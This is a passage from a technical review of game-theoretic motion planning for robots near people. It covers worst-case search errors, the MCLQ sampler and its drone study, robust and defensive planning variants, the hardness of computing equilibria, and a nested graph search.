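with equality only if ŵ is a global maximum. A bad starting guess, too few iterations and a local maximum all have the same kind of effect: they can make the plan look safer than it is, but never more dangerous. A solver that gets stuck while minimising a single agent's own cost errs in the opposite direction.

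For example, a robot drives down a corridor with a door on each side, and a person may step out of either door. The robot's position x runs from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall. If the person steps out at the worst possible moment, the harm is 1 − x from the left door and 1 + x from the right door. The true worst case is therefore 1 + |x|, so the robot should drive down the middle, where this falls to its minimum of 1.

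Now suppose the search starts with a person behind the left door and adjusts the timing in small steps. It finds the worst timing for that door but never tries the other one, so it reports a harm of 1 − x. This is correct in the middle of the corridor. But the robot picks the position with the lowest reported harm, which is x = 1, right beside the untested door. The reported harm there is 0, but the true worst case is 2.

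The same thing can happen in any game. Write φ̂(u) for the reported harm, û for the plan that minimises it, and u* for the plan that is truly best. Then

$$\hat\phi(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat\phi(u^*) \;\le\; \phi(u^*) \;\le\; \phi(\hat u)$$

In the corridor, these four numbers are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The robot's optimisation makes the error worse, because it favours plans whose dangers the search has missed.

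Mistakes in choosing the robot's plan are less serious. If the robot settles on a poor plan but computes that plan's worst case exactly, it may move slowly or stay out of the corridor, but its estimate of the danger will be correct. A designer with limited computing time should therefore spend it first on searching for harmful behaviour.

The one-sided error also affects how to read test results. Finding a behaviour that leads to a collision proves the plan unsafe, but a search can miss such behaviours, so a plan that passes may still be unsafe. A planner with a weak search will also tend to report a lower worst case than a planner with a good one, so a fair comparison would attack each planner's final plan with the same search, the strongest available.

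### How MCLQ looks for harmful behaviour

Christie and Losey call their method Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games, or MCLQ. They designed it to escape the local solutions that trap linear-quadratic planners. It works as follows:

1. Approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic, solve this simpler game with Riccati equations, and use the resulting robot and human actions as a starting guess.
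2. Hold the robot's actions fixed and try N random changes to the human's actions, favouring changes that raise the robot's cost.
3. Hold the human's actions fixed and try one random change to the robot's actions, favouring a change that lowers the cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times.

The robot solves the linear-quadratic game once, at the start of the interaction, then reruns the random search at every time step.

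The search uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If a change to the human's actions raises the cost, the sampler always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability

$$e^{\beta\,(J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}})}$$

and the rule for the robot has the opposite sign. If the human search runs for long enough, it visits each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(βJ), so it spends most of its time on the most harmful ones. A large β concentrates the search on the peaks. A small β lets it wander more, and so escape from local solutions more easily.

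How easily the sampler escapes a local maximum depends on how far the cost drops along the way to a higher one. In the zero-sum game built earlier from the left-or-right example, a search can get stuck at y = 0.960, where the robot's cost is −0.294. The true worst case, on the other side, has a cost of 0.305, and the cost between them drops to −1.011. To get across in small steps, the sampler has to accept a total drop of about 0.72. It would accept a drop of that size about one time in 4 with β = 2, one in 1,300 with β = 10, and one in 1.7 million with β = 20.

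When the person's plan is a single number, one large random change could easily jump straight to the other side. In a plan with 30 time steps, many actions would have to change together consistently, and random changes seldom do that.

With a lower β, however, the sampler spends less time near the peak. Around a smooth peak, the harm it finds is on average d/(2β) below the true maximum, where d is the number of values in the human's plan. For 30 steps with two values each and β = 20, the average shortfall is 1.5. Christie and Losey keep β below 20 because larger values cause numerical trouble and reduce exploration.

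Whether a shortfall of 1.5 matters depends on the scale of the costs. In one of the paper's plots, the collision-cost axis runs from 20 to 140. If the sampler works with costs of that size, the shortfall is minor, but the search can almost never escape a local optimum, because with β = 10 the chance of accepting a drop of just 5 units is e⁻⁵⁰. The search would then behave like ordinary hill climbing with random steps.

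### The last robot move goes unchecked

In the printed algorithm, the sampler evaluates each change to the robot's plan against the human actions it already has. After the last round, it returns the plan without searching for the worst human response to it.

In the corridor, suppose the robot is in the middle and the search has found the person behind the left door, for a harm of 1. The sampler tries moving the robot to x = 0.5 and accepts the move because the harm from the left door falls to 0.5. If this is the last round, the algorithm ends with a computed harm of 0.5, but a person from the right door could cause a harm of 1.5, so the robot would have been better off staying in the middle.

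This mistake can happen in any round, though a later human search may correct it. To minimise the worst case, the sampler would have to compare the worst human reply to the old robot plan with the worst reply to the new one. This would require a new human search before deciding on each robot move, roughly doubling the computation. The algorithm also returns the last human plan it accepted, which may be less harmful than others it visited.

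Some repairs would take little extra computation. The planner could keep a list of the most harmful behaviours found so far and test every new robot plan against all of them. In the corridor, a list with one entry for each door would be enough. The planner could also run one more human search, from several starting points, on the final plan. Replanning already helps to some extent, because the robot carries out only the beginning of each plan before the search runs again. None of these repairs removes the one-sided error, because the searches can still miss a harmful behaviour.

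### What the convergence claims establish

The 2025 version argued that MCLQ does at least as well as a linear-quadratic planner because, when β is very large, the sampler accepts only improvements and so can never end up worse than its starting guess. But the sampler measures improvement against the current human actions. By that measure, the move to x = 0.5 in the corridor is an improvement, even though it raises the true worst case from 1 to 1.5.

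The revision instead gives a probability that the result is close to the optimum. With ξ′ for the pair of plans that MCLQ returns and ξ* for the optimal pair, Christie and Losey state that

$$P\big(\lVert \xi' - \xi^* \rVert \le r\big) \;\gtrsim\; 1 - O\big(e^{-\beta\Delta(r)}\big) - O\big(e^{-MN}\big)$$

where Δ(r) measures how much the costs separate the optimum from plans further than r away. They describe the bound as approximate and say that a sampler that runs for a finite time is not guaranteed to find the optimal trajectory. The O terms hide unknown constants, so one cannot use the formula to work out how many iterations a robot needs.

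The bound is also weakest where local solutions are the main worry. If passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, a second optimum lies far from ξ*. Then Δ(r) is zero for any r smaller than the distance between the two optima, and the first error term does not shrink however large β is.

For costs that are convex in the robot's plan and concave in the human's, the bound becomes

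$$P\big(\lVert \xi' - \xi^* \rVert \le r\big) \;\gtrsim\; 1 - 2e^{-\beta r^2/2} - O\big(e^{-MN}\big)$$

Christie and Losey apply this to a four-dimensional system over ten steps. They say that with β = 10, the probability of landing within one unit of the optimum approaches 99% as the number of iterations grows. The formula gives 98.7% for r = 1, but it has no term for the number of values in the plan, and it has the same form as the standard tail bound for a single normally distributed number.

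The probability falls quickly as the number of values in the plan grows. If the robot chooses two values per step, as in the paper's point-mass tests, its ten-step plan has 20 values. Suppose the plan's cost rises by half the squared distance from the best plan, which matches the exponent in the formula. Then even a sampler that has fully converged at β = 10 lands within one unit of the best plan only about 3% of the time. The 99% figure is therefore not evidence that the method works well, although it may, because small errors in 20 values need not be dangerous.

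### The margin around a human model

If the imagined person can do anything, the robot may have no option except to stay away. MCLQ therefore lets the designer restrict the human search to behaviours close to a forecast:

$$\lVert w^{\text{pred}} - w \rVert^2 \le \lambda$$

The robot relies mostly on its forecast when λ is small and plans for the full worst case when λ is large. Christie and Losey tested this in a simulation with one to ten people, where the robot predicted that each person would walk straight towards a goal. As λ increased from 0.1 to 5, the robot had fewer collisions but took longer routes. The revision adds another option, which limits how far the probabilities of the sampled behaviours can differ from those in the human model.

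The margin limits the sum of squared deviations over the whole plan, so it can permit a long, gentle drift but rule out a sudden swerve of the same total size. Suppose a deviation of size d moves the person d units sideways. Then λ = 1 allows a single jump of 1 unit, or 100 deviations of 0.1 that add up to 10 units. A designer who thinks of λ as a safety distance could easily misjudge which movements it covers.

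The margin also makes the robot depend on its forecast again. In the left-or-right example, the solver predicted that the person would end up at 0.960, but they went to −1.036. The squared distance between these points is just under 4, so with any smaller λ, even a perfect search for the worst behaviour would miss the person's actual choice. If the forecast comes from a local solver, λ has to be large enough to include the other side, and a λ that large may no longer make the robot much less cautious.

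### Simulated people who are not trying to cause harm

Christie and Losey compared MCLQ with two linear-quadratic methods in three simulated settings, averaging over 100 runs. With point masses, linear dynamics and quadratic costs, all the methods had similar costs, as theory predicts. In a driving task with non-quadratic costs, MCLQ came closest to the exact solution, which took more than an hour to compute. In the third setting, two seven-joint robot arms shared a workspace, one standing in for the human. The state had 26 dimensions, and the researchers did not compute an exact solution. They say MCLQ came closest to the upper value in all three settings, but they had no upper value for the arms to compare it with.

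MCLQ was also the fastest method in these tests, which matters for a robot that has to replan continually. The cost results are weaker evidence about safety. The simulated human pursued its own goal, chose its actions with some randomness and assumed the robot would keep repeating its last action. The experiment therefore measured the robot's average cost around an ordinary, slightly erratic person. A test of worst-case planning would need simulated people who look for weaknesses in the robot's plan.

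The driving cost raises another issue. At each step, it adds the squared distance to the goal and a penalty for closeness:

$$\eta\, e^{-d^2/\eta}$$

where d is the distance between the robot and the human. This penalty can never exceed η, even when the two overlap completely. With η = 1, being one unit from the goal costs as much as a full overlap. Unless η is large enough, the robot could reach even the exact upper value with a plan that accepts a collision to save time.

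The revision also tests what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person. The simulated people ignored the robot, avoided it or followed it, and the robot assumed one of these three behaviours. Starting positions lay between −100 and 100, and coming within 5 units counted as a collision. The average number of collisions tended to be lowest when the model matched the person's behaviour. When the robot assumed the person was following it, it kept further away and took longer to reach its goal. The averages, including those for a linear-quadratic baseline, ranged from 0.19 to 1.12 collisions, so some collisions occurred even when the robot had the right model. MCLQ with this margin (λ = 1) therefore reduced risk but did not guarantee safety.

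### The drone study

Christie and Losey also tested MCLQ with 24 people. Each participant walked between stations to collect Lego blocks and build a tower while a small drone circled the room. Participants spent five minutes with MCLQ and five with a planner based on iterative linear-quadratic games, without being told which was which. Half started with MCLQ. The researchers counted a collision whenever the drone came within 0.5 m of the person, even without contact.

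MCLQ had fewer collisions, and the participants rated it as safer and more attentive. The drone also completed slightly more circuits, though this difference was not statistically significant. But the printed statistics contain an error. The paper reports the results as F values from an analysis of variance, and the p-values do not match them. They fit much better if the same numbers are t values:

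| Measure | Printed result | p if it is an F value | p if it is a t value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | F(2, 86) = 4.16, p < 0.001 | 0.019 | < 0.001 |
| Circuits completed | F(2, 86) = 1.50, p = 0.14 | 0.229 | 0.137 |
| Felt safe | F(2, 24) = 2.33, p < 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| Seemed attentive | F(2, 24) = 2.37, p < 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.026 |
| Seemed predictable | F(2, 24) = 1.84, p = 0.073 | 0.181 | 0.078 |

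The first number in the brackets is also wrong for an analysis of variance, since a comparison of two methods has one degree of freedom, not two. The researchers most likely ran t-tests and mislabelled them, in which case their conclusions stand. If the numbers are F values, the difference in collisions is still significant at the 5% level, but the differences in the ratings are not.

The study had 48 five-minute sessions, but the 86 degrees of freedom in its test imply nearly twice as many measurements, so some participants probably contributed several measurements for the same planner. If the test treated these as independent, its p-values are too small.

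There is still reasonably good evidence that MCLQ kept the drone further from people than the baseline did, but the study does not show why. The planners differ in more than their ability to escape local solutions. For example, MCLQ also searches the true dynamics and costs directly, and can limit the human's behaviour with a margin. Running MCLQ with and without the rule that accepts changes for the worse, while keeping everything else the same, would isolate the effect of escaping.

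### Two other ways to limit the worst case

The margin λ is one compromise between trusting a forecast and planning for the worst case. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) limits how long the planner assumes the other driver will behave dangerously. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the planner assumes each other agent can depart from its equilibrium plan.

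| | What limits the imagined opponent | Can the search miss the worst behaviour within that limit? | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christie and Losey | Distance from a forecast | Yes | Simulated agents and 24 people |
| Chiu and colleagues | Time | Yes | Simulated cars and a simulated pedestrian |
| Qin and colleagues | Distance from an equilibrium plan | No, if the dynamics are linear | Two to eight simulated aircraft |

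In the defensive driving game, the robot plans as if the other drivers are distracted for the first T_adv seconds and then behave normally. While distracted, each driver tries to reduce the squared distance to the robot's car. Afterwards, they try to avoid a penalty for getting too close. The whole plan covers 15 seconds.

Chiu and colleagues simulated a car coming the other way on a two-lane road. With no hostile phase (T_adv = 0), the robot's car hardly left its path, because its planner predicted that the other car would swerve. With a hostile phase of 5 seconds, the robot's car swerved slightly, which was enough to delay any possible collision until after that phase. In a second scenario, with a turning car and a pedestrian at a junction, a hostile phase of 1 second made the robot's car accelerate and swerve to the right. The solver took less than a second in both scenarios.

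This model treats distracted drivers as more hostile than they usually are, since few of them steer towards another car, but it underestimates how long they can stay distracted. The robot replans regularly and starts each plan with a new hostile phase, so it does not assume that a distraction must end at a fixed time. But it can still put off evading for as long as it predicts that the other driver will recover in time to make way. If the distraction lasts longer than predicted, the robot may react too late.

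Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the largest T_adv that changes the robot's plan only slightly compared with T_adv = 0. This keeps the robot from driving too cautiously, but it gives the least protection in scenes where a safe plan would have to be very different from the normal one. The solver also uses iterative linear-quadratic games, and it finds only local equilibria. It may find that the other car could swerve in front of the robot but miss a more dangerous swerve behind it, so the one-sided error remains.

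### A worst case that the robot can compute exactly

Qin and colleagues avoid this error under certain assumptions. They build on the strategically robust games of Lanzetti and colleagues, in which each player expects the others to stay near their equilibrium strategies but not to follow them exactly. Qin and colleagues apply the idea to air taxis and delivery drones. Each aircraft plans against an imagined opponent that can change another aircraft's controls, as long as the squared changes sum to at most ε². Setting ε = 0 gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and increasing ε protects against larger departures from it.

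For every time step, the opponent tries to bring the two aircraft as close together as possible. If the dynamics are linear, the positions the opponent can reach form a convex set, and the distance from a point to a convex set has no local minima other than the global one. The planner can therefore find the worst case almost in closed form, with only a short search for a single multiplier.

In the experiments, the formula becomes very simple. Each aircraft moves by a tenth of its control at every step, and ε is 2, so after k steps the opponent can shift it by up to 0.2√k. If the planned distance between the aircraft is d, the worst-case distance is

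$$\tilde d_k = \max\big(0,\; d_k - 0.2\sqrt{k}\big)$$

The opponent can close a gap of 0.63 units in 10 steps and 0.89 in 20. Within these limits, two aircraft flying towards each other are therefore at risk of a collision, but two on parallel paths 2 units apart are not.

Qin and colleagues measured the area between each new path and the ordinary equilibrium path. The robust planner changed the paths by 0.252 in the head-on case and by 0.109 in the parallel case. Increasing the penalty for closeness changed them by 0.516 and 0.449, so it pushed the aircraft apart almost as much in the parallel case, where there was little danger, as in the head-on case. The robust planner took 1.41 to 2.01 times as long as the ordinary one, and this ratio did not clearly increase from two aircraft to eight. Qin and colleagues did not report how often aircraft collided when others departed from their plans.

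The opponent solves a separate problem for each time step, so the planner guards against an aircraft that could be in the worst place at every moment, which no single trajectory can achieve. The planner therefore tends to overstate the danger within the budget, whereas an incomplete search tends to understate it.

Choosing the aircraft's own paths is still a non-convex problem, and Qin and colleagues solve it with a gradient-based method. If the opponent can close the whole gap at some time step, the worst-case distance there is zero and stays zero when the path changes slightly, so that time step gives the solver no slope to follow out of danger. The penalty there is high, about 37, but finite, so the solver can return a path on which a collision is possible within the budget. The researchers suggest adding a minimum separation to the cost in future work.

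The budget also measures deviations from one particular equilibrium. In these experiments, an aircraft that ends up 2 units away from its predicted position, for example because it passed on the other side, is outside the budget unless ε is at least 4.5. The exact calculation depends on linear dynamics and on a cost that always rises as the distance shrinks. A car cannot move sideways, so the positions it can reach within a given effort may not form a convex set, and the search for its most harmful manoeuvre can again have several local solutions.

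## Can a solver find the global equilibrium, or prove that it has one?

A worst-case planner has to find one global maximum, the most harmful thing the person could do. To establish a Nash equilibrium, a planner has to complete two global searches, one for each player, to confirm that neither has a better plan. The difficulty is easiest to see when checking a finished answer.

### Checking a candidate

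Suppose a solver returns the plans u* and w*. The most that each player could gain by changing its own plan alone is

$$g_R = J_R(u^*,w^*) - \min_u J_R(u,w^*), \qquad g_H = J_H(u^*,w^*) - \min_w J_H(u^*,w)$$

Neither gain can be negative, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are zero. If neither gain exceeds ε, the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Checking a pair avoids the circling and drifting that can occur when solving the game, because each search runs against a fixed opponent. But each search must find the minimum over every feasible plan, and an obstacle or another agent makes that problem non-convex. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, recall a known result that no method can efficiently find the global minimum of a general non-convex function, or even a point with nearly as low a cost.

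As in worst-case planning, an incomplete search can only underestimate how much a player could gain by deviating. It can therefore rule out a candidate equilibrium by finding a profitable deviation, but finding none does not prove that the candidate is a global equilibrium.

In the left-or-right example, the solver put the person at y = 0.960, where the cost is 0.294. The slope there is zero and the cost curves upwards, so the derivative test passes. Checking every position within 1.5 units of that point would cover about two thirds of the range from −1.5 to 1.5. That check would also pass, because the person's cost stays above 0.294 until y is below −0.565. By moving beyond that point, the person could lower their cost by up to 0.60.

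A proof needs a lower bound on the cost everywhere, including at points where it was never computed. On this range, the slope of the person's cost never exceeds 7.8 in size. If an engineer divides the range into 234 equal cells and computes the cost at the centre of each, the true minimum can therefore be at most 0.05 below the lowest value found. This takes little computation when the plan is a single number, but a plan with 20 numbers would need about 10⁴⁷ evaluations at the same spacing. Smarter methods discard whole regions at once, but the computation they need in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

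Published guarantees sometimes rest on a local check. In *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) plan for a racing car by solving the first-order conditions for its own plan, with the added constraint that the rival's plan is the best response to it. In practice, a neural network learns that response from data. Their theorem states that any solution is a local Nash equilibrium when the response map is exact. But the proof infers that no nearby plan is better from first-order conditions alone, which are necessary but not sufficient. A plan that is worse than every nearby plan can also meet them. The abstract mentions regularity conditions, which would close this gap if they included a second-order condition. The paper also reports a residual, the distance between the rival's plan and the learned response. A small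 residual shows that the plan agrees with the network, but not how much either car could gain by changing its plan.

There may also be no equilibrium to find. Daskalakis's lecture slides, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, use a version of the earlier game on a line, in which one player wants to be close and the other far away. Wherever they stand, one of them would rather move. If the players may randomise, an equilibrium always exists when the costs are continuous and the sets of allowed plans are closed and bounded, but it may require randomising over infinitely many plans. Daskalakis therefore considers a weaker target, the first-order local equilibrium, which always exists if those sets are also convex and the costs are smooth. Players can check it using only what they know about their own costs. These are good reasons to compute local equilibria, but finding one does not replace the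 global check.

### Convex costs and compatible gradients

If each player's cost is convex in its own plan, checking becomes easy, because a local minimum of each deviation problem is also global. Finding the equilibrium can still be hard. Balduzzi (2017), in *Strongly-Typed Agents are Guaranteed to Interact Safely*, notes that convex games on closed, bounded and convex sets always have a Nash equilibrium but that finding one is often intractable. He proves that gradient descent does converge to one if the costs are smooth and no player's step hurts another. For a robot and a person, the condition is

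$$\nabla_u J_R \cdot \nabla_u J_H \ge 0, \qquad \nabla_w J_H \cdot \nabla_w J_R \ge 0$$

at every pair of plans. The first inequality means that when the robot moves downhill on its own cost, the person's cost does not rise. Balduzzi calls such games safe, a narrower use of the word than in robotics, since it concerns small steps in a computation.

Few encounters meet this condition. When two parties need to step aside in a corridor, the robot saves effort by stepping aside less, which leaves more for the person to do. The same conflict arises whenever both want to go first. Monotone games, a broader class of convex games, allow some conflict. Write z for both plans together and G(z) for the two players' gradients, each with respect to its own plan. The game is monotone if

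$$\langle G(z') - G(z),\; z' - z \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Suitable gradient methods find equilibria of monotone games. But monotonicity implies that each player's cost is convex in its own plan, so a game in which a player can choose to pass on the left or the right is not monotone.

### Potential games

The common function F of a potential game tracks every player's incentives exactly. If one player changes its plan, its cost changes by as much as F does:

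$$J_R(u,w) - J_R(u',w) = F(u,w) - F(u',w)$$

and likewise for the person. A global minimiser of F is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since any profitable deviation would lower F further. With one function to minimise, the solver need not circle, but F can still have several valleys, and a local minimiser need not be a global equilibrium.

A small change to the left-or-right example shows both possibilities. Let the person also care about separation, with weight k:

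$$J_R = k(x+y)^2, \qquad J_H = (y^2-1)^2 + 0.3y + k(x+y)^2$$

Here F is J_H. It has a local minimum at x = −0.960 and y = 0.960 for every positive k. With k = 0.1, the person can lower their cost from 0.294 to about 0.084 by crossing to the left, even if the robot stays where it is, so the local minimum is not a Nash equilibrium. With k = 1, the person's cost has only one minimum while the robot stays put, and crossing towards the robot would raise it. The point is then a global Nash equilibrium, although F is lower on the other side. A planner that finds the global minimum of F would choose the other equilibrium, but a person who had already gone right would have no reason to leave.

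Human-robot costs fit this structure when each player's cost is a private term plus the same penalty for closeness, P(u, w). The players can weight P differently, because dividing a player's whole cost by a positive constant does not change its preferences. The costs do not fit when the penalties have different shapes. For example, a driver following another car keeps a gap, while the driver in front may hardly consider the car behind. Racing does not fit either, because blocking helps one car by hurting the other. Rabbani and colleagues call the potential structure powerful but too restrictive for competitive encounters in general.

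*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) addresses traffic situations that are not potential games. It takes a game with a finite set of manoeuvres, replaces it with the closest potential game and solves that one. It then calculates how far the costs can change before the solution stops being an equilibrium. This margin also covers errors in the car's estimates of other drivers' costs. The paper tests the approach on highway lane changes.

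If every cost in the substitute game is within δ of the true cost, the difference in cost between two plans is off by at most 2δ, so an equilibrium of the substitute game is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the original. It is also an exact equilibrium of the original if every deviation is worse by at least 2δ in the substitute game. A finite set of plans can have such a gap, but a continuous set cannot, because a tiny deviation changes the cost by only a tiny amount.

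### Hidden monotone games

Some costs look non-convex only because of the variables in which a program expresses them, such as steering commands instead of positions. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, study games in which each player tunes control variables θ, a smooth map χ turns them into hidden variables z = χ(θ), and the game is monotone in z. Their method rescales each gradient using the derivatives of χ. With one variable per player, the continuous-time version is

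$$\dot\theta_i = -\frac{1}{\chi_i'(\theta_i)^2}\,\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

which moves z exactly as if the player were descending in z directly. The discrete algorithm handles many variables and players. For strongly monotone hidden games, Sakos and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t rounds with noisy gradients, and by a constant factor per round with exact ones.

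The map χ must have no critical points, so that small changes in θ can produce any small change in z. Any local minimum in θ is then also a local minimum in z, and a convex cost has no false local minima. In the left-or-right example, the person's cost has a false local minimum at 0.960, so no such map can make it convex in z. Hidden structure can therefore handle awkward steering geometry or a neural network's weights, but not two separate ways round an obstacle.

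Convexity is much more plausible once a designer has fixed who passes on which side and in what order, as in Geiger and Straehle's merging model. The solver must still compare the different combinations of side and order.

### What the hardness results prove

Theorists have shown that, without such structure, even modest goals can be out of reach in zero-sum games whose cost is neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. The same difficulty applies to general-sum solvers, because zero-sum games are a special case of general-sum games.

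Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, separate two problems. The global problem is to decide whether any pair of plans exists from which neither player can gain more than ε by any allowed change. They prove that this is NP-hard, even when ε is a fixed constant and the cost is smooth. (No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.)

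The local problem asks only that neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ, where

$$\delta < \sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$$

and L limits how fast the slope can change. Within that distance, curvature can add less than ε to a player's gain, so the condition is close to asking for a stationary point. Such a point always exists. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete when linear constraints tie the two players' choices together. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. With a single cost to minimise, gradient descent solves the corresponding problem in a number of steps proportional to L/ε.

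The role of the joint constraints remained unclear for several years. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the two players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear cost, which is linear in each player's plan when the other's is fixed. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) then proved PPAD-hardness without coupling, where every variable can take any value between 0 and 1 whatever the other player does. Earlier proofs had used the constraints to keep the players' choices nearly equal. Without such constraints, this is hard to enforce in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. In the new proof, any solution also solves at least one of two problems already known to be hard.

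Both kinds of constraint occur in robotics: limits on acceleration apply to each player separately, while a minimum distance ties them together.

PPAD-hardness leaves open the possibility of a fast algorithm for the whole class. Bernasconi and colleagues rule this out for methods that get information about the cost only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. They prove that, under the same independent limits on every variable, any such method needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries and a required accuracy that tightens only polynomially.

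Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem stays hard even when each player chooses just one number between 0 and 1. A deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an ε-approximate rest point of gradient descent-ascent. If the method can also read the program that computes the cost, the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD, so a running time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy is unlikely. This has limited importance for a robot, because a planner rarely needs many digits and a grid handles two numbers easily.

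These theorems describe worst-case cost functions, so they don't predict how often a planner will fail on a pavement. ALGAMES, for example, converged in nearly all of its merging tests. But the theorems do rule out a general-purpose solver that is always fast and always right. They also concern points that meet weak local conditions, so even a robot that finds such a point easily must still check whether it is a global equilibrium.

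### Why many random starts help but prove nothing

An obvious remedy is to run a local solver from many random guesses. If a fraction p of the guesses leads to the right solution, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

In the left-or-right example, p is about 0.525 for guesses spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The chance that ten runs all miss the true minimum is then only about 0.06%, a large improvement for little work.

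But the engineer does not know p. If only one guess in a thousand leads to a narrow overtaking gap, a thousand runs have a 37% chance of missing it. If 100 runs all end at the same answer, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of guesses lead to other answers. That bound does not show how much better another answer might be or how likely a person is to choose it. The fraction of guesses leading to each answer can also shrink quickly in a crowd, because passing ten pedestrians on either side gives 1,024 combinations.

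Restarts are harder to use in a game than in ordinary optimisation. With a single objective, the solver keeps the best answer it finds. In a general-sum game, one answer may be better for the robot and another for the person, and neither has to be an equilibrium. The solver must search for profitable deviations from each candidate, and random starts can miss those too. Starting once on each side of every obstacle is usually a better use of computing time than starting at random, but it gives a proof only if the solver can find the global optimum within each case.

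### Searching a graph instead

Engle and colleagues avoid derivatives in the game itself. Their method, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, replaces each robot's continuous motion with a graph. Each vertex is a state with a position, heading, speed and steering angle. Each edge is a one-second manoeuvre that the vehicle can physically carry out. The method then runs two searches, one inside the other:

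1. The outer search extends joint trajectories one edge at a time, starting with those that look cheapest on a designer's overall cost, such as a weighted sum of the robots' costs.
2. Whenever it considers a joint trajectory, the inner search holds all but one robot fixed and looks for a cheaper path for that robot.
3. If any robot has a cheaper path, the method discards the joint trajectory and everything that would have grown from it.
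4. Otherwise, the outer search keeps the trajectory and continues until all the robots reach their goals.

Both searches use A*, a standard algorithm that ranks partial paths by their cost so far plus a lower bound on the remaining cost. The outer search never builds the full joint graph, which would grow exponentially with the number of robots.

Discarding partial trajectories as soon as they fail to be equilibria saves most of the work. This is justified by a lemma: if a whole trajectory is an equilibrium, so is every initial part of it. Suppose a robot could reach its position at step 5 at a lower cost. It could take that path and then rejoin its original plan. Because costs add up along the path, this would lower the cost of its whole trajectory, so the original could not have been an equilibrium.

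Engle and colleagues measured solving times on a laptop. The table gives their results for a goal distance of 7.

| Map | Vertices in each robot's graph | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 7,560 | 3.31 s | 396.1 s |
| Random obstacles | 6,300 | 0.051 s | 15.1 s |
| Two-lane road | 5,138 | 0.034 s | 10.7 s |
| Racetrack | 693 | 0.097 s | 60.3 s |

Adding a third robot multiplied the computation time by 120 to about 620. A more distant goal made less difference. On dense maps, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than an older graph search that keeps many candidate trajectories at each joint state. These times exclude building the graphs in advance, which took several hours for one overtaking scenario. A robot can reuse a graph, so the building time matters less in a fixed warehouse than on unfamiliar streets.

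### What the nested search certifies

Engle and colleagues state that their method finds the best equilibrium on the graph. But the graph only approximates continuous motion. With one-second edges, it may contain no path on which a car brakes 0.3 seconds later, even if that would be better. They expect that finer graphs can make the approximation as close as desired, but leave the proof for vehicles with realistic dynamics to future work.

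The inner search also checks less than their definition of an equilibrium requires. The definition compares a robot's path with every path of the same length from the same start, but the algorithm compares it only with those that also end in the same final state. In the left-or-right example, the algorithm would compare a trajectory that ends with the person at 0.960 only with others that end there. It would never test the better choice on the left, so it would accept the false equilibrium.

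Dropping this restriction would break the lemma, because a robot that ends up somewhere else cannot rejoin its original plan. A path through deep mud may be a robot's best way to reach a goal, even though standing still would score better over the first few steps. The method therefore checks that no robot has a better-scoring path to the same place at the same time. This is close to a full check when every robot has a fixed destination and arrival time, but much weaker when robots also choose their destinations.

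The printed cost formula also appears inconsistent with the reported results. Each robot's cost is 1 per edge plus a penalty for closeness, which Engle and colleagues set to zero in their intersection and racetrack overtaking examples. Every path with n edges then has cost n, so the inner search can never find a lower-cost path of the same length. Changing the robots' priorities could not affect the result either, but it did. The program presumably uses a slightly different cost, perhaps one that stops counting when a robot arrives.

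The optimality argument also has a gap, because both searches, as printed, keep only the lowest-cost path to each vertex. Suppose two joint trajectories reach the same joint state, and the outer search keeps the one with the lower cost. On the next step, robot 1 may have a profitable shortcut if robot 2 took the lower-cost route, but not if robot 2 took the other route and blocked the shortcut. The search then rejects the extension, although the discarded trajectory would have led to an equilibrium. The inner search can make the opposite mistake and accept a trajectory that is not an equilibrium. It may miss a profitable deviation in which a car waits for another to pass, because a quicker path has already reached the same vertex. Adding the time step to each vertex would fix the waiting problem, but fixing the outer search would require keeping more than one trajectory per joint state, which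 would slow the method.

The approach is still useful because it can compare overtaking with staying behind, which a local solver often cannot do. But it produces an open-loop plan. Engle and colleagues say that computing equilibria currently takes too long for real-time feedback, and replanning did not prevent most collisions in their mismatch experiments.

### A proof about costs does not bind a person

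Suppose a future solver removes all these limits and proves that both gains, g_R and g_H, are exactly zero. The proof shows that the person could not lower the cost the designer assigned to them, provided the robot carries out its part, but it does not limit what the person does.

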